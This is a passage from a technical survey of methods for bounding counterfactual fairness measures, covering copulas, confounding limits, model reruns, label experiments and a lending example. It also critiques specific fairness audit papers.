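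Bodik argues that the correlation ρ between a person's outcomes in the two settings is usually positive because the same hidden traits affect both. Across more than 30 real datasets, it was always positive and typically above 0.5. For some people, extra measurements can reveal part of what the two outcomes share, and in a dataset on twins this put ρ between 0.5 and 0.7. The evidence supports starting with positive values, but estimates for treatments may not carry over to a protected attribute. For example, ρ would be negative if a lender rewarded a trait in one group and penalised it in the other. The method also assumes no hidden confounding.

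An analyst who can't settle on a value for the correlation could give it a probability distribution. *Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference for Quantile Residual Life* (2026), an analysis of Alzheimer's disease, does this with a Gaussian copula. Its main results assume that a person's two event times are independent given the covariates. Its sensitivity analysis draws a new correlation for each set of model estimates, without refitting the model. The analyst chooses this distribution, like the priors in the sampler for COMPAS, and cannot use the data to correct it.

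### Using covariates to narrow the range

Good covariates can reduce the need for a copula. In *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, Sun and Zhang (2026) apply the Fréchet limits separately at each covariate value and then average them. They prove that the averaged limits are never wider than the limits for the whole population.

The lender in the earlier example receives equal numbers of strong and weak applications. It approves strong ones at rates of 90% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and weak ones at 30% and 20%. If the records show which applications are strong and there is no other confounding, the flip rate is between 10% and 30% for strong applications and between 10% and 50% for weak ones. The overall range is 10% to 40%, compared with 10% to 90% without this information. The range narrows as the covariates predict decisions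 more accurately.

Sun and Zhang also address hidden confounders, using an instrumental variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Under further mathematical conditions, they recover a stand-in for the hidden causes and, from it, the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. This removes the need for Γ but leaves the relation between a person's two outcomes unknown, so to obtain individual counterfactuals they assume that people with the same covariates keep their rank. A protected attribute rarely has a suitable instrument, because the instrument would have to change a person's race or sex and have no other link to the decision.

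### Limiting curvature

In *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) restrict the shape of the equations for continuous outcomes instead of choosing a copula. They assume no hidden confounding and ask what outcome to expect in the other setting for people whose actual outcome is known. They criticise earlier methods for making the equations too simple, citing the additive form of Kilbertus and colleagues.

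The argument is easiest to picture with two hidden causes as the axes of a square map. Each setting has its own map, where height is the outcome and contour lines connect points of equal height. A person's actual outcome places them somewhere on one contour of the map for the actual setting. Their expected counterfactual is the average height along that same line on the map for the counterfactual setting.

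If the contours of the second map can bend freely, almost all of this line can lie on very high or very low ground without changing the overall distribution of heights. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that the expected counterfactual can then take any value in the range of possible outcomes, however smooth the equations are. Their sensitivity parameter κ limits how sharply the contours can curve, and they prove that any finite limit rules out values at the ends of that range.

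Limiting curvature can still leave a wide interval. Suppose loans in both groups are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and a member of group 1 received $2,000. Without a limit on curvature, the expected loan for such a person as a member of group 0 could be anywhere in that range. Under the strictest limit, κ = 0, all contours are straight and the formula gives $2,000 to $18,000. The expected loan is $2,000 if people keep their rank and $18,000 if ranks are reversed.

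There is no practical way to calculate the exact bounds for a given κ above zero. Melnychuk and colleagues approximate them with a neural network that penalises curvature, but the relation between the size of the penalty and κ is unknown. In tests on two simulated datasets, a stronger penalty moved the bounds towards those for κ = 0, as the theory predicts. Training was sometimes unstable, and some intervals were too narrow, a serious fault in a method meant to show the full range of possibilities.

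### The methods compared

| Method | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Change in a prediction when group changes | Additive equations, limited correlation between errors | Worst case for two variables, possibly only a local maximum for more | The equations fix how a person's outcomes are related |
| Rho and colleagues | Any counterfactual fairness measure | Causal diagram, discrete variables, a prior | Posterior interval, not a worst-case bound | Results depend on the diagram and the prior |
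| Peña | Shares of people who would benefit and be harmed | Limits on outcome rates in hidden subgroups | Valid bounds if the limits are correct | Leaves the relation between outcomes open |
| He and Li | Share of people who would do better under treatment | A copula of chosen strength, a limit Γ on confounding | Interval for each pair of ρ and Γ | Data cannot confirm the copula |
| Bodik | One person's outcome in the other setting | No hidden confounding, a chosen ρ | Prediction interval that is accurate in large samples if ρ and the copula are correct | Data alone do not determine ρ |
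| Sun and Zhang | Joint distribution of a person's two outcomes | Recorded confounders, or an instrument and rank preservation | Never wider than bounds without covariates | Wide if the covariates predict poorly |
| Melnychuk and colleagues | Expected outcome in the other setting, given the actual one | No hidden confounding, continuous outcomes, limited curvature | Excludes the extremes in theory, approximate in practice | κ is hard to judge, and computed intervals can be too narrow |

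## What can an auditor conclude when confounders are unmeasured?

Most of these methods use records of past decisions. An auditor who can also run the lender's software or experiment on its staff can answer some counterfactual questions exactly, without assuming any limit on hidden confounding.

### Running the model on altered files

Suppose the lender replaces its loan officers with a program that applies the same rule. The program stores all its inputs: group, birthplace, the state of the file and N. The auditor changes only the group field in all 1,000 stored applications and reruns the program. The rule sets the bar 0.1 higher for group 1 than for group 0 when all other inputs are equal, so 100 of the 1,000 decisions change.

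This 10% is exact, whatever hidden causes exist, because the auditor sees both decisions on every file.

The uncertainty returns when the auditor asks about the full flip rate of 20%, which includes the effect of group on the files. People still collect the documents, and nobody knows which files in group 1 would have been complete if their owners had been in group 0. The auditor can bound the flip rate by running the program on both versions of each file, provided that group does not affect birthplace or N. If the 200 group-1 applicants had been in group 0, 100 would get a loan with either version, 50 with neither, and 50 only with a complete file. Group 1's approval rate under A = 0 is therefore between 50% and 75%, whatever hidden causes affect the files. With only the lender's records of group and decision, that rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A change of group would certainly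 alter 12 of the 200 decisions and might alter another 50, so the flip rate in group 1 is between 6% and 31%.

Changing the protected attribute's field in an application shows how the program would treat the same application under another label. In their paper on selection, Fawkes and colleagues distinguish this from asking what an applicant would have been like if born with a different attribute. If a law school wants to know whether it would admit a woman had she been a man when she applied, her grades and test score should stay as they are. If it wants to know whether it would admit her had she lived her whole life as a man, both might have been different, and running the admissions model cannot show how.

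A program with no group field always passes the first test, even if it relies on proxies for group. To detect such reliance, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model that tries to predict the protected attribute from how much each input contributed to each decision. If it does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the audited model treats the groups differently. But the inspector would also flag the third lender, which ignores group and favours city-born applicants. Birthplace contributes to this lender's decisions and is associated with group, so the contributions predict group even though group has no effect on the decisions.

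### Experimenting on the people who decide

An auditor can run a program twice on the same file, but a loan officer cannot decide the same case afresh. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) generalizes the loan officer's limit by assuming that each person or case can go through each causal process at most once. It calls a distribution "realizable" if an experimenter can draw samples from it under that constraint.

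Counterfactual randomization works within this constraint. At the original lender, an experimenter could record each applicant's real group, then show one label to the officer who collects the documents and a different label to the officer who decides.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines whether a query is realizable. It goes through the causal diagram and records the value each process would have to receive. If a process would need two different values for the same person, the query is not realizable. When the experimenter can separately change the value each process receives, a query is realizable exactly when none of the variables it depends on appears under two different settings.

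| Query at the lender | What the experimenter would have to do | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's approval rate as group 0 | Show both officers label 0 | Yes |
| Group 1's approval rate as group 0, with its actual files | Show label 1 to the first officer and label 0 to the second | Yes |
| Share of refused group-1 applicants who would have been approved as group 0 | Decide again after the refusal | No |
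| Flip rate | Decide each case under both labels | No |

The second row gives the direct effect for group 1. Estimating this effect from records required limits on confounding and the assumption that no hidden cause affects both the file and the decision, but the experiment requires neither. At the original lender, the experiment would show an approval rate of 60% instead of 50%.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, if other drivers react to red cars. Unrecorded road obstacles affect both speed and the system's decision. The auditors recolour the cars in the footage. Making a blue car appear red doesn't change how fast it was driven, so the change in tickets measures the direct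 effect of colour even though the obstacles are unrecorded.

The 2025 paper also simulates a college with two models, one for admission and one for financial aid. Applicants' names signal their race, and the college can give the two models different names for the same applicant. The fairness measure compares how often applicants are admitted but refused aid when both models receive a name signaling race 1 with how often this happens when the aid model receives a name signaling race 0 instead. Of 1,000 classifiers trained on interventional measures, nearly half exceeded the 5% limit on the counterfactual measure. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure itself almost always stayed within the limit.

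Raghavan and Bareinboim describe the college's aim as a promise to individuals that an admitted candidate refused aid would also have been refused it as a member of the other race. Their measure compares only averages, so it can be zero even if some candidates would gain aid and as many others would lose it if their race were different. Because both models are software, the college could check the promise directly by running the aid model twice on each application.

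These experiments depend on a correct causal diagram and on a label that carries everything the decision-maker learns about the attribute. In the college example, the name must be the only part of an application that indicates race, an assumption Raghavan and Bareinboim consider more defensible in highly standardised procedures. The experiments also change only how the decision-maker perceives the attribute, so they cannot show what grades a student would have earned had they grown up as a member of another race.

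Better experimental design cannot make the flip rate directly measurable. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment within their constraint can sample Y_0 and Y_1 together, whatever the causal diagram. In their 2026 paper, they add that realizable data and a diagram never determine an unrealizable query exactly, although such data can narrow its bounds. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) therefore classifies the joint probability of two such outcomes as an assumption, not as a possible trial. For example, assuming that nobody gains approval by moving to group 1 would let the two experimental approval rates determine the flip rate.

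### Auditing past decisions

An auditor who has only records knows neither the confounding nor how a person's two decisions are related. For opaque rankings, Ferrara proposes testing whether the protected attribute still predicts the result after accounting for the recorded features. This is a level-one test. If birthplace were missing from the original lender's records, the test would miss the lender's direct penalty of 10 points, because both groups have the same approval rate for each kind of file.

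Records from another period can supply some of the missing information. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study whether treatment reaches the patients who need it. Their measure is the share of patients treated among those who would die without treatment:

P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, G = g),

where T is treatment, Y(0) = 1 means death if untreated, and G is the patient's racial group. By Pearl's convention this is a level-three quantity, since it combines the treatment people actually received with their outcome under no treatment. But the intervention is on treatment. The measure compares patients in different racial groups and does not ask what would have happened to anyone had their race been different.

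Nobody can observe how treated patients would have fared without treatment. Byun and colleagues estimate their risk without treatment from data collected before the drug existed, assuming that patients with the same recorded features had the same untreated risk in both periods. A new variant of the virus could make this assumption false.

Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and that doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the 50 would have survived without treatment, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed treatment received it. The treatment rate among those 90 is therefore between 44% and 56%, however strong the confounding is. Byun and colleagues calculate such bounds at each value of the covariates and average them.

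One audit examined the use of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid in a US database of 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of them with confirmed infections. Without a limit on confounding, the bounds were uninformative because death was rare. The researchers then added a parameter γ, which limits the ratio between the treatment probabilities of two groups with the same recorded features: patients who would survive untreated and patients who would die untreated. For γ up to 1.11, the treatment rate among patients who would die untreated was lower for Black patients than for white patients. The gap between Black and Asian patients held up to γ = 1.21.

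When deaths are rare, each group's true rate under the bound γ can be up to γ times higher or lower than the rate estimated by assuming no confounding. Confounding can work in opposite directions in the two groups, so their intervals separate only if the estimated rates differ by a factor of more than γ². The adjusted treatment rate for needy white patients must therefore have been at least 1.23 times the rate for Black patients, and the rate for Asian patients at least 1.46 times.

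Byun and colleagues judged whether 1.11 is large by comparing it with the strength of the link between diabetes and treatment, which they measured as 1.09. They conclude that only a hidden cause more influential than diabetes could explain the disparity. That is reasonable for a single cause, but two independent causes as strong as diabetes could together reach 1.09², or about 1.19. This combined strength would be enough to explain the difference between Black and white patients, but not the one between Black and Asian patients.

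The researchers also considered a more exact definition of need, covering patients who would die without treatment and survive with it. They did not try to bound it, because it involves both outcomes for the same patient and would require much stronger assumptions.

### When the records describe the wrong outcome or the wrong people

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines three sources of error besides confounding. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one that matters, as when an employer uses biased performance reviews to measure staff quality. The data may omit part of the population. Or the institution may influence the outcome through another policy, as when a lender charges some borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. The researchers found at least one of these problems in each of the 14 standard fairness datasets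 they checked, and all three in about 60% of them.

The method searches all causal models that fit the data and a stated limit on the error. Its introductory example is the level-three query P(Ŷ(1) ≠ Ŷ(0)), the flip rate of a prediction Ŷ, but the main experiments concern parity measures, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups. With faulty outcomes or missing people, these measures are level-one quantities in a population that the data misrepresent. For the third problem, the experiments use versions that also involve an intervention on the institution's policy.

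On the Adult dataset of US incomes, 5% wrong outcomes and 5% missing people were enough to raise the upper bound on the disparity to its maximum for a predictor trained to have equal error rates. Across the datasets, equality of approval rates was the most robust criterion because it does not depend on the recorded outcome. Criteria based on how often positive predictions are correct were the most fragile.

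Even that robust criterion can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose 50 members of group 1 never applied because they expected a refusal, though the lender would have approved them. Including them would raise group 1's approval rate to 150 out of 250, or 60%, the same as group 0's, even though they would make up less than 5% of the enlarged pool.

*The Fragility of Fairness* also shows how much one assumption can affect the bounds. In a model of COMPAS, removing the arrow from people's unrecorded features to the error in the recorded outcome sharply narrowed the bounds on two error measures and made a third exactly identified. The paper therefore recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which later assumption drives the result.

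People who don't apply also create a problem for counterfactuals. Suppose half of each group in the wider population would make strong applications, and everyone applies except half of the weaker candidates in group 1. Two thirds of group 1's applicants are then strong, compared with half of group 0's, so selection has created confounding that was absent from the population. Tan's condition can cover this confounding if the auditor sets Γ to at least 1.5. But a quarter of group 0's applicants would not have applied as members of group 1, so they would have received no decision, whatever value of Γ the auditor chooses.

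Fawkes and colleagues derive a test for this problem in their 2022 paper. Many causal fairness models assume that the protected attribute shares no hidden causes with anything else. If this holds for sex in the general population, it can hold in a dataset only if selection satisfies

P(S_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_a' = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a'),

where S = 1 means that a person is in the data and S_a is their inclusion with sex set to a. Changing someone's sex may change their chance of inclusion only in proportion to the overall inclusion rates of the two sexes.

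The Adult dataset fails this test. It includes everyone in a census sample who meets fixed rules about earnings and hours worked, and its inclusion rate for women is slightly under half the rate for men. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her probability of being included as a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, no model with independent hidden causes can give the right counterfactuals for this dataset, although several published studies have applied such models to it. In these models, counterfactual fairness guarantees only demographic parity.

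### A robustness claim from 2026

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that a bank publish a causal diagram before it deploys a model, marking each path from the protected attribute to the decision as admissible or inadmissible. Its Causal Harm Rate is the share of applicants whose decision would change if the attribute changed only along the inadmissible paths, with admissible mediators left at their observed values. This is a flip rate for selected paths, so it belongs to level three. The bank would also cryptographically sign each decision record together with the diagram. The signature prevents the bank from choosing a more convenient diagram later, but it cannot show that the original diagram was right.

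The measure was tested on 10,000 credit applicants simulated using summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The protected attribute was gender, and any rate above 5% counted as non-compliant.

| Simulated bias | Men's approval rate minus women's | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.6 points | 1.2% |
| Gender acts only through admissible variables | 6.6 points | 0.0% |
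| Direct penalty for women | 28.7 points | 43.0% |
| Penalty for applicants over 55 | 9.7 points | 38.6% |

Kareem and Çeliktaş checked the third result against hidden confounding by adding one binary hidden cause to the model. They set its strength to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each time refitting the equations and recalculating the rate. The lower confidence limit never fell below about 21%, so they call the finding robust to modest confounding. They report a similar result for a German credit dataset, where the rate was 20.4% and the lower limit stayed at or above 17.2%.

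This grid tests whether the result holds under one particular kind of hidden cause at four strengths. A bound at Γ = 1.5 covers every hidden cause up to that strength, whereas each point on the grid describes a single fitted model. All the models on the grid share the same diagram, form of equations, number of hidden causes and way of linking a person's decisions in the two settings.

In Kareem and Çeliktaş's results, the diagram matters more than anything on the grid. When they removed the arrow from gender to the outcome, the rate fell from 43.0% to 1.2%, and the non-compliant model passed. The analysis of the German data assumes that a forbidden direct effect exists, so it cannot be evidence for that effect. The last row of the table has another problem. In the printed equations, age does not depend on gender, so changing an applicant's gender could not change whether they are over 55.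 A penalty for older applicants therefore cannot explain a Causal Harm Rate of 38.6% for gender.

If gender is an input to the bank's model, an auditor can measure its direct use by changing the gender field and counting the decisions that change, without a diagram or a grid. The auditor needs the causal model only for the other paths.

### Recording what a finding depends on

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, propose a document called a Causal Card to accompany each fairness finding. It records the decision and the exact claim, the causal models considered, the important assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives, its status ("stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved"), and what the institution will do about the finding. Kareem and Çeliktaş's result for the direct penalty would count as assumption-sensitive if a diagram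 without the arrow from gender were plausible.

The worked example applies three causal discovery algorithms to the Adult dataset. The first finds a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. The second finds the direct path from sex but no path from race. The third, Fast Causal Inference, is the only one that allows for hidden common causes, and it confirms only a path from marital status. An analyst who ran just the second algorithm might report that race does not affect salary. Zanna and colleagues would let the analyst say only that this algorithm found no such path in these data.

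They acknowledge that they have no general rule for deciding which alternative models are plausible, and that they have not tested whether the cards change what institutions do. The card also has no separate entry for the level of the query or for the relation between a person's two outcomes. An auditor could add both with a short procedure:

1. State the query in symbols, with its level and whether an experiment could sample it.
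2. Name the people it covers, because an interval for all applicants can hide the uncertainty about a small group.
3. Draw the assumed graph, including possible hidden causes and how people entered the data.
4. State the limit on confounding and, separately, the limit on how a person's outcomes under different settings are related. If there is no limit, say so.
5. Report the whole interval, with an allowance for sampling error.
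6. Give the breakdown value for the exact claim.

For the original lender, with only group and decision on record, two such reports would read as follows, before any allowance for sampling error:

| | Effect on group 1 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does group lower these applicants' approval rate? | How many decisions would differ in the other group? |
| Level | Three by Pearl's convention, realizable | Three, not realizable |
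| People | 200 members of group 1 | All 1,000 applicants |
| Graph | Group affects decision, hidden causes may affect both | The same |
| Limit on confounding | Γ = 1.2 | Γ = 1.2 |
| Limit on how the two decisions are related | Not needed | None |
| Interval | 2 to 16.7 points | 1.7% to 98.3% |
| Breakdown value | 1.25 for "some penalty" | 1.25 for "some decisions", 1.11 for "at least 5% of decisions" |

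An auditor needs only a limit on confounding to show that group changes at least some decisions. Certifying that group changes few decisions also requires a low upper bound on how many it changes, and the auditor must justify an assumption about how each person's two decisions are related.

### What an interval that contains zero means

The original lender imposes a direct penalty of 10 points on group 1 and the neutral lender imposes none, but their records are the same. At Γ_Y = 1.4, those records bound the direct effect for group 1 between −12.5 and +13.6 points. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the zero inside the interval as proof that the original lender is fair, or the 13.6 as proof that the neutral lender discriminates. Zanna and colleagues also warn that failing to establish unfairness under one causal model does not justify calling a system fair.

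An auditor can claim near-fairness only if the whole interval lies within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points in either direction, the records support that claim only up to a Γ_Y of about 1.14. Above that value, they are also compatible with a direct penalty of more than 5 points. To find out whether such a penalty exists, the auditor needs the applicants' birthplaces, access to the decision rule, or an experiment with the labels.
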